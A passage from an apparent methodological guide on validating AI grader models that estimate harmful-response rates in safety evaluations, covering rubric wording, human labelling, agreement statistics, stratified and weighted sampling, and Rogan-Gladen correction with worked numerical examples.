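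The experiment had no human labels, so it shows that the prompts disagree but not which is right. Each wording, like each threshold, in effect creates a separate grader. If evaluators checked all 12 wordings against human labels from the same corpus and corrected each rate, the corrected rates should agree apart from sampling error. Prompt sensitivity is therefore most dangerous when evaluators don't correct a rate, or correct it using error rates measured with a different wording. It also lets an evaluator who picks the wording after seeing the results choose from a wide range of headline figures.

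### A plain rubric against elaborate methods

More elaborate prompting does not reliably make a grader agree more with people. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares several ways of turning a rubric into a grader. The simplest puts the original rubric in one prompt. In criteria decomposition, a model breaks the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric to be longer and more structured. Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for the instructions that score best on a set of synthetic responses.

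One of their four tests used the same 596 HarmBench completions as Gao's comparison. They summed the three human labels, each 0 or 1, to get a reference score from 0 to 3. The table gives the average distance between the grader's score and that reference, divided by the length of the scale, so lower values are better.

| Grader model | Single rubric | Criteria decomposition | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
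|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.116 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |

The single rubric had the lowest error with every model, though it barely beat prompt optimisation with the two mini models. Metaprompting did very badly. Four of the five models had almost exactly the same error with it as a grader that gave every completion a zero. That error would be about 0.44, because the human majority called about 45% of these completions harmful.

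The single rubric's advantage may come partly from the data, because Dev and colleagues took its wording from HarmBench, whose designers had tuned their GPT-4 prompts on the same completions. The five models are also old, and none is a reasoning model. On a biology test, a method that checks one required item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, so splitting up a rubric can help a small model with a long checklist. The results support starting with a plain rubric and adding structure only if it improves agreement with human labels.

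### Separate labels for tuning and validation

Testing a prompt on the same labels used to choose it overstates its accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tries 12 prompts on 200 labelled responses, 16 of them harmful, and every prompt has a true sensitivity of 80%. Some prompts will do better than others by luck. If their errors were independent, the best of the 12 would catch about 15 of the 16 on average, an apparent sensitivity of nearly 95%. Using 95% instead of 80% in the flagged-rate equation for the invented corpus lowers the estimated harmful rate from 8% to 6.7%.

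Different real prompts produce many of the same errors, so the bias is usually smaller than this, but it does not disappear. Fresh labels remove it because the evaluator did not use them to choose the prompt. If the evaluator changes the prompt again after seeing the validation results, the validation sample has become a tuning set and the final grader needs new labels.

The tuning responses can come from a pilot run on other requests, which keeps near-copies of them out of the validation sample, but they should still resemble the corpus. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation did badly because it fitted quirks of the synthetic responses used for tuning. With GPT-4.1, the optimised prompt had nearly five times the error of the plain rubric it started from.

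A similar problem arises when the model under test was trained on a grader's scores. Eshuijs and colleagues rewarded their models with scores from Llama 3.1 8B but measured harm with GPT-4.1 mini, so that a model could not look good just because it had learned to score well with Llama.

### Responses without a verdict

Graders sometimes return no readable verdict. This happened in 4.6% of Zhang's gradings, and the main analysis left those responses out. The same share of the invented corpus would be 460 responses. If the grader flagged 11% of the rest, the reported rate would be 11.0% excluding the missing verdicts, 10.5% counting them all as harmless and 15.1% counting them all as harmful. That range is much wider than the usual margin of 0.6 points.

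Zhang found similar shares of missing verdicts for all 12 prompts, and calculated that counting the missing verdicts as harmless barely changed the swings. That calculation is hard to rely on because it starts from a swing of 6.4 points for GLM-5's responses, while the main results give 18.6. Similar shares across prompts also don't show whether verdicts were missing equally often for harmful and harmless responses. A grader that tends to refuse to grade dangerous text would lack verdicts mainly for harmful responses, and leaving those responses out would lower the reported rate of harm.

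Evaluators can reduce the number of missing verdicts by retrying a fixed number of times with the same prompt. It is best to treat any that remain as a third verdict, "none", and to collect human labels for those responses as for the other two verdicts. Evaluators can then estimate their harmful share instead of assuming it.

### Who labels, and under what conditions

The definition of harm largely determines who can apply it. Most careful readers can tell whether a model refused, but it may take a chemist to tell whether a synthesis route would work. In a small pilot, Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants grade student essays and three research assistants grade biology answers, then compared their grades with experts' grades. On essays, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric had a normalised error 3 points lower than the administrative assistants', after adjusting for differences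 between individual graders. On biology, its error was 1.5 points lower than the research assistants', but that difference could be due to chance.

The pilot points to a risk in hiring labellers without the relevant knowledge, although it did not cover harmful content. If the labellers make more mistakes than the grader, many of the grader's apparent errors will be labelling mistakes. One compromise is to hire non-specialists for most of the labelling and have specialists check part of it, much as Schwinn's team reviewed some of its hired labellers' work.

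Labellers should not see the grader's verdict, score or explanation, because a plausible explanation can draw them towards the grader's answer and make the grader look more accurate than it is. The name of the responding model should also be hidden so that its reputation doesn't influence the labels. Pattison and colleagues withheld it from their grader for the same reason. Rechecks should not be limited to labels that contradict the grader, because labelling mistakes that agree with it would then go uncorrected and inflate its measured accuracy.

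One label per response is risky when harm is rare. Suppose an inattentive labeller marks 2% of the harmless responses in the invented corpus as harmful. That adds 184 false positives to the 800 responses that are actually harmful. A perfect grader would then seem to miss 184 of 984 harmful responses, and its measured sensitivity would be 81%. If three such labellers voted and their errors were independent, the majority would mislabel only about 11 harmless responses, and the perfect grader's measured sensitivity would be 99%. Evaluators can get the same majority with fewer labels by having two people label every response and a third label only those on which they disagree, because two matching labels already decide the vote.

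Voting cannot correct a misunderstanding that all the labellers share. An adjudicator who knows the rubric well can read both labellers' reasons and decide, and may notice that the same kind of case keeps recurring. This is a reason to add a rule to the rubric if the cases are in the tuning set, but the rubric stays unchanged for the validation sample. The labels from before adjudication are worth keeping, because agreement statistics are calculated from them.

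Labelling also exposes people to descriptions of abuse, violence and self-harm. Labellers should know this before they agree to take part, and should be able to limit their hours, avoid particular categories and stop without losing pay. For long projects, it is sensible to offer support from a counsellor. Some responses contain dangerous information, which can rule out crowd platforms. Dev and colleagues did not publish the rubrics for their biology tests because of the sensitive content.

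Letting labellers skip responses can bias the estimated share of harmful responses. If labellers skipped a tenth of the harmful responses in the invented corpus and none of the harmless ones, the harmful share among the rest would be 7.3% instead of 8%. Passing skipped responses to another willing labeller avoids most of this bias.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers' raw agreement is the share of responses on which they match. The chance agreement in Cohen's kappa is the share on which they would match if each kept their own rate of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random:

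kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Before the main study in *Blind Refusal*, two reviewers each passed or failed the same 100 test cases. They agreed on 93%, and their pass rates were 83% and 84%. By chance, they would both pass 0.83 × 0.84 of the cases and both fail 0.17 × 0.16, so they would agree on 72.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724), or 0.75.

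The same raw agreement can mean much less when harm is rare. In every case in the table below, two labellers read 200 responses and disagree on 14, so they agree on 93%. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be the one who said "harmful".

| Responses each labels harmful | Labelled harmful by both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (50%) | 93 | 93% | 0.86 |
| 16 (8%) | 9 | 93% | 0.52 |
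| 8 (4%) | 1 | 93% | 0.09 |

In the last row, the labellers agree on 185 harmless responses but only one harmful response. Their labels would be nearly useless for estimating a grader's sensitivity, even though 93% agreement looks reassuring.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's labels to calculate how much disagreement to expect by chance. In the middle row, the labellers disagreed on 14 of 200 items, a rate of 0.07. The pool holds 400 labels, 32 of them "harmful", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 32 × 368 / (400 × 399), or 0.148. Alpha is 1 − 0.07 / 0.148, or 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful than kappa when there are more than two labellers, when some labels are missing, or when a graded scale makes some disagreements worse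 than others.

Agreement can also vary a great deal between questions about the same response. Pattison and colleagues had two reviewers check GPT-5.4's gradings of 200 responses. Kappa between the grader and the two reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93 on whether the model helped, deflected or refused outright, and the reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.88. Kappa between the grader and the reviewers was only 0.56 and 0.50 on a separate flag, which recorded whether a refusal cited some harm beyond breaking the rule, such as physical danger.

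The second question requires more interpretation, which may explain the gap. Each kappa value compares one reviewer with the grader, so the low values do not show that the reviewers disagreed with each other. The grader applied the flag too often, but whenever it did not apply it, the reviewers' consensus agreed. An overall agreement figure such as kappa does not show whether a grader errs in one direction or both, so evaluators also need the two-by-two table.

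### When more than one label is reasonable

Adjudication assumes that one label is right, but sometimes neither is. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give too little context, from vague ones, which depend on a poorly defined concept. An explanation of how to open a common lock may be harmful or harmless depending on who asked for it, so collecting more labels will not settle which it is.

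In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that raters should select every label they consider reasonable, which forms a "response set". The usual practice is instead to make each rater pick one label and take the majority as the truth. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, graders chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen with response sets.

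The two methods estimate different quantities. Suppose that in the invented corpus, all labellers would call 600 responses harmful and 9,000 harmless, and would accept either label for the remaining 400.

| What counts as harmful | Harmful rate |
|---|---|
| "Harmful" is a reasonable label | 10% |
| Labellers must choose, and split evenly when in doubt | 8% |
| Labellers must choose, and say "harmless" when in doubt | 6% |
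| "Harmful" is the only reasonable label | 6% |

A forced-choice rate therefore depends on both how many responses are contested and how labellers tend to choose when in doubt. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues' *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that forced choices alone cannot separate the two, even if labellers make no mistakes.

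The number of labels per response affects what a forced-choice rate measures. If each labeller calls a contested response harmful 30% of the time, single labels give a harmful rate of 7.2%, a majority of three gives 6.9%, and a majority of very many labellers would give 6%.

Forced choice also distorts the check on the grader. If labellers split evenly on the 400 contested responses, a grader that flags them all gets 200 false alarms and one that passes them all gets 200 misses, although none of those verdicts is unreasonable. The comparison is least reliable when people tend to choose one label for contested responses and graders tend to choose the other. In a simulation of that case, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard agreement measures were only weakly related to how well a grader would do in use.

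On 30% of items in the same simulation, the decision based on one rating differed from the decision based on the whole population of raters. That figure is probably too high for a safety corpus, because the simulation drew raters' opinions uniformly at random, which makes contested items common, whereas most responses to harmful requests are plain refusals.

Guerdan and colleagues also found that forced choice understates how common a property is. In an example with toxic comments, they assumed that 5% of the raters who had not chosen "toxic" would have accepted it as a reasonable label, and the estimated share of toxic comments doubled. The direction of this change follows largely from the definitions, because a rater who picks "toxic" must also consider it reasonable, so the response-set count can only be equal or higher. The size of the change is uncertain because the 5% is an assumption,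 and nobody had asked those raters for response sets. The forced-choice figure is too low only if the evaluation should count everything that a reasonable person could call toxic.

The cheapest remedy when estimating a harmful rate is to give labellers and the grader a third option, "either label is reasonable". Guerdan and colleagues found in simulation that one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings without it. In the invented corpus, evaluators could then report that 6% of responses are clearly harmful and another 4% are contested. Evaluators who already have forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of label for a subset of items and estimate how one maps to the other. Guerdan and colleagues tried this with 200 paired ratings, assuming that the mapping is the same for every item.

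## Drawing a validation sample that represents the corpus

Once evaluators have fixed the rubric and the grader, they must choose a few hundred responses for people to label. This validation sample represents the corpus if every response in the corpus had a known, nonzero chance of being selected, called its inclusion probability. A hand-picked set doesn't meet this condition even if it exactly matches the corpus's mix of models and harm categories, and it might leave out most of the grader's mistakes. A random sample can consist of half flagged responses when only 11% of the corpus is flagged and still give sound estimates, provided the analysis accounts for the unequal inclusion probabilities.

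### Weighting by inclusion probability

The analysis allows for them by giving each sampled response a weight, the inverse of its inclusion probability. A response that had a 1 in 20 chance of selection stands for 20 responses. With each label equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and N responses in the corpus,

estimated harmful rate = (1/N) × Σ (label / inclusion probability)

where the sum runs over the sample. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average because a harmful response with an inclusion probability of 5% enters 5% of the possible samples and counts as 20 when it does, so its average contribution is exactly 1. A response with an inclusion probability of zero never contributes, and no weight on the others can make up for it.

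To fill in the two-by-two table, evaluators add up the same weights for the sampled responses in each cell, then calculate sensitivity and specificity from the totals. For this to work, they need to draw the sample from a complete list of the corpus, including any responses without a verdict, and save each response's inclusion probability beside its label.

### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every response has the same inclusion probability, so the weights cancel and the estimate is the share of the sample that people labelled harmful. For 400 labels from the invented corpus, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or 2.7 percentage points.

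A simple random sample doesn't commit evaluators to a particular analysis, and it remains useful even if the grader is worthless. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) covers 37 text-annotation tasks from social science, whose labels were used in 2,361 tests for a difference between two groups. With 100 human labels and no grader, about 10% of tests found a difference that did not exist. When human labels replaced the model's on the sampled texts without statistical correction, 30% to 40% of tests did so. Even with 1,000 human labels and no grader, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, since a small sample often misses a real difference.

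However, a simple random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Of the 400 responses, about 32 would be harmful and the grader would have missed about six of those, so the estimate of its sensitivity would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. A harm category that makes up 1% of the corpus would have about four labeled examples, too few to estimate anything about it.

### Stratifying by the grader's verdict

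Evaluators can do better by dividing the corpus into strata, groups that they sample at different rates. The grader's verdict is a convenient basis because the grader has already read every response. The estimate combines the harmful shares that people find in the two strata:

estimated harmful rate = share flagged × harmful share of flagged sample + share passed × harmful share of passed sample

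In the invented corpus, people would on average judge 58.2% of the flagged responses and 1.8% of the passed ones harmful. The estimate is 0.11 × 0.582 + 0.89 × 0.018, or 8%. The evaluators know exactly what share of the corpus is flagged, so sampling error comes only from estimating the two harmful shares.

How precise the estimate is depends on how they divide the labels. For each stratum, let W be its share of the corpus, p its harmful share and n its number of labels. A single label in the stratum has a standard deviation of σ = √(p × (1 − p)), and the variance of the estimate is the sum over strata of

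W² × σ² / n

Adding one label to a stratum lowers this variance by about W² × σ² / n². As long as that reduction is larger in one stratum than in the other, moving a label there improves the estimate. The best allocation, called Neyman allocation, makes the reductions equal, which happens when n is proportional to W × σ.

W × σ is 0.11 × 0.493, or 0.054, for flagged responses and 0.89 × 0.133, or 0.118, for passed ones, so about 126 of the 400 labels should go to flagged responses and 274 to passed ones. The standard deviation for passed responses is about a quarter as large, but there are eight times as many of them, so a small error in their harmful share can shift the overall rate more than a larger error among flagged responses.

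| Design, 400 labels | Flagged | Passed | Margin for harmful rate | Margin for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 44 | about 356 | ± 2.7 points | ± 13.9 points |
| Proportional allocation | 44 | 356 | ± 2.0 | ± 12.9 |
| Equal split | 200 | 200 | ± 1.8 | ± 16.5 |
| Neyman allocation | 126 | 274 | ± 1.7 | ± 14.2 |

A simple random sample would need about 990 labels to match the 1.7-point margin from Neyman allocation. The margins are approximate, especially for sensitivity, because the sample of passed responses contains only a few harmful ones.

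Stratifying by verdict barely improves the estimate of sensitivity, because that estimate depends mostly on how many harmful responses the grader missed, which can be found only by labeling responses it passed. The best allocation for sensitivity is close to proportional, and even that leaves a margin of error of 13 points.

Neyman allocation requires a guess at the harmful shares before labelling starts. The guess can come from the tuning set and doesn't need to be accurate. An evaluator who expected 0.5% of passed responses to be harmful, when the true share is 1.8%, would label 185 flagged and 215 passed responses and get a margin of 1.76 points instead of 1.69.

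### When the passed sample contains no harm

Sometimes people find nothing harmful among the passed responses they label. With 200 labels, this would happen about 3% of the time in the invented corpus, even though it contains 160 misses. If a share x of the passed pool is harmful, the chance that 200 random draws are all harmless is about (1 − x)^200, which drops to 5% when x is 1.5%. A sample of 200 with no harmful responses is therefore still consistent with about 1.5% of the passed pool being harmful, or some 130 responses. With 640 correct flags, 130 misses would mean a sensitivity of 83%, although the estimate from the sample would be 100%. A quick approximation of the upper bound on x is 3 divided by the number of labels.

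### A stratified check with and without weights

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for attacking models through text, images, audio and video. Its grader, GPT-5.2, sorts responses into five classes, and the researchers stratified their human check by these verdicts. They labelled 50 responses graded as compliance, 50 graded as partial compliance, 40 from the other three classes, and 30 with no valid verdict because a content filter had blocked the grader.

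When only full compliance counted as harmful, kappa between the grader and people was 0.61 on the 140 responses with verdicts. After weighting by how common each verdict was among all the responses, kappa was 0.67 and accuracy was 98%. Precision for compliance was 0.58 with or without weights, because it was calculated from a single stratum, where every response has the same weight.

Recall is different because it combines strata. Wang and colleagues report a recall of 0.94 for compliance in the unweighted sample (29 of 31 compliant responses). Their weighted kappa and accuracy imply a recall of only about 0.8 in the full set, because the two misses came from verdicts that are far more common there than in the sample. An estimate based on two misses is very uncertain, but it is still unsafe to assume that 0.94 holds for the full set. The same calculation suggests that fewer than 3% of the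 responses were compliant, so the 98% accuracy mostly reflects how rare compliance was.

People judged all 30 blocked responses in the sample to be refusals or to contain nothing usable. By the same bound as before, up to about 10% of blocked responses could still be harmful. This would barely change Wang and colleagues' attack success rates, because only 38 of 6,900 multi-turn runs ended without a usable verdict.

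### Strata from a second grader

Another way to make misses easier to find is to run a second grader on the whole corpus and sample more heavily where the two disagree. Take the second grader described earlier, which has the same error rates as the first and repeats many of its mistakes. Together they divide the invented corpus into three strata:

| Verdicts | Responses | Harmful | Labels under Neyman allocation |
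|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 928 | 560 | 125 |
| Only one flags | 344 | 160 | 47 |
| Neither flags | 8,728 | 80 | 228 |

The margin of error for the harmful rate falls from 1.7 to 1.4 percentage points. The estimate has the same form as before, with three terms instead of two. Responses on which the graders disagree make up 3.4% of the corpus and get 12% of the labels. Most labels still go to responses that both graders passed, where the remaining missed harmful responses are hard to find.

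Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, used a design of this kind to check whether graders could tell right answers to financial questions from wrong ones. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements, without seeing the graders' verdicts. Each labelled disagreement therefore has a weight of 1, and each labelled agreement a weight of about 11. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the human labels on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%.

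These figures imply that DeepSeek was right on about 58% of the disagreements and 94% of the agreements. An unweighted average of the two groups would have put its accuracy at 76%. Both graders made roughly three fifths of DeepSeek's errors, so the agreements needed labels too.

Strata can also be defined by how far a panel of graders agrees. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents act safely when their tasks involve a risk. People checked the verdicts of five graders on 84 actions. The panel matched people on 37 of the 38 actions where the graders were unanimous (97.4%), but on only 29 of the 46 where just a majority agreed (63.0%).

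The overall agreement of 78.6% comes from a sample in which 45% of the panel's verdicts were unanimous. If 80% were unanimous across a corpus, the same agreement rates for unanimous and split verdicts would give 90.5%. Weighting can adjust for that difference, but it can't extend the result to models whose actions people never checked. The 84 actions were drawn only from four leading models, whereas the benchmark covers 20, including weaker ones that acted unsafely far more often.

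### Strata for models and harm categories

Evaluators who want a separate estimate for each model or harm category need to make each one a stratum with enough labels. The overall rate is then the average of the strata's estimated rates, weighted by their shares of the corpus. Stratifying reduces the overall margin of error only if harmful rates differ between strata, or if evaluators label more responses in the more variable strata. Evaluators can also stratify by response length, which is useful when a grader does worse on long responses.

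Dividing the sample by model and harm category leaves few labels in each group. If 400 labels are split equally among four models, each with a harmful rate of 8%, a simple random sample within each model estimates that model's rate with a 95% margin of error of 5.3 percentage points. Dividing each model's labels equally among five harm categories leaves 20 per cell, with about one or two harmful responses in each. That is too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity for a particular model and category, although the full sample can still estimate the overall harmful rate.

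### Sampling in proportion to predicted error

Strata sort responses into a few groups, but evaluators can also give every response its own inclusion probability. In the active sampling that Baumann and colleagues tested, a small machine-learning model predicts how likely the grader is to be wrong from its verdict and stated confidence. The chance of selection is proportional to the predicted error, mixed with 10% uniform sampling. The weighted estimate can then start from the grader's own total and correct it:

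estimated harmful rate = flagged rate + (1/N) × Σ ((label − verdict) / inclusion probability)

Only grader errors contribute to the sum, because the label and the verdict cancel when they match. The design is efficient if it often selects items the grader got wrong.

A simpler method, which Baumann and colleagues also included in their comparison, is to select the responses on which the grader is least confident. All other responses then have an inclusion probability of zero. This rules out Design-based Supervised Learning, one of the corrections they tested, which works with badly biased verdicts but requires inclusion probabilities that are known and not close to zero. A sample of the least confident verdicts can help improve a prompt, but it cannot be used to estimate the harmful rate of the corpus, and it contains none of the grader's confident mistakes.

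Sampling in proportion to predicted error can put too many labels on likely errors, even when the error probabilities are known. In the invented corpus, 41.8% of flags and 1.8% of passes are wrong. If the predictions were based only on these two rates, this method would send about 297 of 400 labels to flagged responses and 103 to passed ones, for a margin of 2.4 points, which is worse than proportional allocation. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the predicted error would send 149 and 251, for a margin of 1.7 points, almost the same as Neyman allocation.

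Very small inclusion probabilities also make the estimate unstable. A response with a 0.2% chance of selection has a weight of 500, so a single unexpected error would move the estimated rate for the hypothetical corpus by 5 points. Drawing 10% of a 400-label sample uniformly at random gives every response at least about a 0.4% chance of selection, which limits the effect of a single error to 2.5 points.

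### A daily sample on a large platform

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used risk-based sampling for more than a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate the share of each day's views that went to such content. In production, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

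views × (risk score + a small constant)

The score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The constant keeps every item with views in the running, and items without a score get a stand-in value such as the day's median. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the estimate is

Σ (views × label / draw probability) / Σ (views / draw probability)

Adding the risk score to sampling by views increased the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. The score affects only which items enter the sample, so a poor score should widen the interval without biasing the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with 10,000 labels, making the score much less accurate widened the interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

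The simulation also shows that emphasizing risky items too heavily can widen the interval. Using the score in this way narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring it, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power filled 20% of the sample with violations but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

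People check a random subset of the language model's labels, drawn from the same daily sample. An item's chance of being checked is its chance of entering the daily sample times its chance of then being selected for the check. Weighting the items to account for this makes the measured error rates apply to what users saw. Error rates from a conveniently chosen test set would not apply if the language model made more mistakes on, say, widely viewed content. Dobi and colleagues also include many harmless items in the check, because estimating a small false positive rate requires many of them.

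### Uniform, stratified and active sampling compared

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) compared sampling methods on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents with expert safety labels. The experts judged 52.5% of the conversations unsafe, while the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 65.5%. In each of 1,000 trials, Martinon and colleagues revealed about 100 expert labels and estimated the unsafe rate. Three of the methods combined the labels with the grader's verdicts through prediction-powered inference, which corrects the grader's average by its average error on the labelled sample. The last column gives the number of labels that a simple random sample would need, without a grader, for an equally narrow interval.

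| Method | Width of 90% interval | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, labels only | 0.164 | 100 |
| Random sample with grader | 0.137 | 143 |
| Stratified by application, with grader | 0.131 | 157 |
| Active sampling, with grader | 0.135 | 148 |

All four methods produced intervals that contained the true rate about as often as they should. Most of the gain came from using the grader's verdicts, and better sampling added the equivalent of only 5 to 14 labels. Active sampling relied on the grader's stated confidence, which may have predicted its errors poorly. About half the conversations were unsafe, so the comparison is weak evidence about corpora in which harm is rare and sampling matters more.

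Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels per stratum for this type of interval. Their test used 100 labels across five strata, an average of 20 each, and the intervals remained reliable, but ignoring the recommendation would be much riskier if harm were rarer.

Their software, GLIDE, also sets the Neyman allocation from the spread of the grader's verdicts within each stratum. This works for strata such as finance or programming, but not for strata defined by the verdict itself, where every verdict is the same and the spread is zero. For those strata, evaluators need to estimate the spread from human labels collected in a pilot.

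### Choosing a subset that matches the whole

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which responses people label when estimating how strongly a grader's scores correlate with human scores. It draws 20 random subsets and calculates how closely the grader agrees with other models on each. People then label the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the full set. Unlike active sampling, which selects informative items, this method selects a typical group.

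Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match on 15 sets of human ratings of summaries, stories and medical texts, using 5 to 50 labels. On average, it reduced the estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. Its average error was lower in 83.8% of comparisons, but a single Metric Match sample had a lower error than a single random sample only 53.8% of the time, and about 50% of the time with 50 labels.

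Unell and colleagues' method seems most useful for a quick pilot with very few labels. They knowingly accept bias to reduce the average error, so the usual interval for a random sample no longer applies. Matching on agreement between models also can't reveal mistakes that the models share. For estimating a harmful rate, proportional allocation by verdict does something similar, because it makes the sample's flagged rate equal the corpus's. It also keeps the inclusion probabilities known.

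Metric Match also beat stratified sampling in these tests, but the stratified version took equal numbers of items from each range of grader scores and did not reweight them. The result isn't evidence against stratified sampling with proper weights.

### Common faults in the sample

Some evaluators send only flagged responses to people for labelling, as Schwinn and colleagues did in the coin-flip audit. In the invented corpus, this would show that 58% of flags are right, so at least 6.4% of the corpus is harmful. It would miss the harmful responses that weren't flagged, which make up another 1.6% of the corpus, and more labels would only narrow the interval around 6.4%. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, with detectors for eight behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as a chatbot claiming to have emotions. On several outside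 datasets, they checked only flagged responses, and they state that they therefore can't estimate recall or how common the behaviours are.

Only 2.7% of the labels in Akpinar and colleagues' synthetic corpus were positive, so they balanced the classes for their main check. In that check, a language model's labels matched a human annotator's on 92.4% of 2,959 judgements. They warn that this figure does not describe accuracy on the whole corpus, a caveat that many papers leave out.

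A balanced sample can be misleading without weights, as the equal split of the invented corpus shows. People would find about 116 harmful responses among the 200 flagged and about 4 among the 200 passed. Treating all 400 alike gives a harmful rate of 30%, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 70%. Weighting each flagged response by 5.5 and each passed one by 44.5 gives the correct values of 8%, 80% and 95%, apart from sampling error.

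The bias from choosing only clear cases is harder to correct. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed so they could treat the remaining labels as correct. That suited their experiment, but error rates from such a set apply only to clear texts. If a grader is wrong on 3% of clear responses and 30% of doubtful ones, and a tenth of the corpus is doubtful, its overall error rate is 5.7%, nearly twice the rate for clear responses. If evaluators exclude doubtful responses, they need to exclude them from the corpus by the same rule and report how many there were. Shang and colleagues did this when they removed four scenarios with unclear user requests, and similar ones, from the benchmark itself.

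Responses to the same request often resemble one another, and so do the grader's errors on them. Ten labels for one request therefore provide less information than one label for each of ten requests. If evaluators choose requests at random and label m responses to each, a common approximation is

effective number of labels = number of labels / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between labels for the same request. With 10 labels for each of 40 requests and a ρ of 0.3, 400 labels are worth only about 108. The margin for an 8% harmful rate is then 5.1 points instead of 2.7.

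Spreading the labels over more requests avoids most of this loss. When several labels do share a request, evaluators can get a valid confidence interval by resampling whole requests rather than individual responses. Shang and colleagues built the 1,249 items in their benchmark from 157 source scenarios, so they resampled the scenarios rather than the items. Akpinar and colleagues similarly kept all responses from one test case together when they split their data, so that near-copies could not end up in both the training and test sets.

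Whether the clustering of responses by request matters depends on the claim. A simple random sample of responses gives a valid confidence interval for the corpus it came from, even if the corpus has 20 responses to every request. A claim about other requests of the same kind needs a wider interval, because a new set of requests could be easier or harder for the model to refuse.

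## Correcting the reported rate and its interval

Evaluators can use a random validation sample to correct the flagged rate and to calculate an interval that includes the grader's errors. Suppose people label 400 random responses from the invented corpus, and the sample happens to contain slightly more harm than average:

| | People say harmful | People say harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 28 | 20 | 48 |
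| Grader passes | 8 | 344 | 352 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

The labels alone give an estimated harmful rate of 9.0%, while the true rate is 8%. The grader flagged 12.0% of the labeled sample but only 1,052 of the other 9,600 responses, or 10.96%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, PPI (prediction-powered inference) and its refinement PPI++ combine these numbers in different ways.

### Rogan-Gladen: solving for the true rate

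Solving the flagged-rate equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (flagged rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flagged rate minus the rate at which the grader would flag items if none were harmful. The denominator is Youden's J, the amount by which the flagged rate rises as the true rate goes from 0 to 1. The sample gives a sensitivity of 28/36, or 77.8%, and a specificity of 344/364, or 94.5%. The corrected rate is therefore (0.1096 − 0.0549) / 0.723, or 7.6%.

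All three inputs are estimates, and each adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use the delta method, which multiplies the variance of each input by the square of how strongly the result responds to it. If the flagged rate rises by one point, the corrected rate rises by 1/J points. For specificity the factor is (1 − true rate)/J, and for sensitivity it is −(true rate)/J. The variance is then

[flagged × (1 − flagged) / unlabelled + (1 − true)² × spec × (1 − spec) / harmless labels + true² × sens × (1 − sens) / harmful labels] / J²

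An average sample of 400 contains 368 harmless and 32 harmful responses. With the corpus's real error rates, the terms in the bracket are 0.000010, 0.000109 and 0.000032. Dividing their sum by 0.75² gives a variance of 0.000269 and a 95% margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Specificity contributes 72% of the variance, even though it is estimated from 368 of the 400 labels, because it applies to the harmless responses, which make up 92% of the corpus.

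Weak graders are very hard to correct because the variance is divided by J². This multiplies the margin by 1.33 when J is 0.75 and by 2.5 when J is 0.40. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to grade a smaller model's answers to biology exam questions and estimated J at 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. That interval includes zero, where the correction is undefined.

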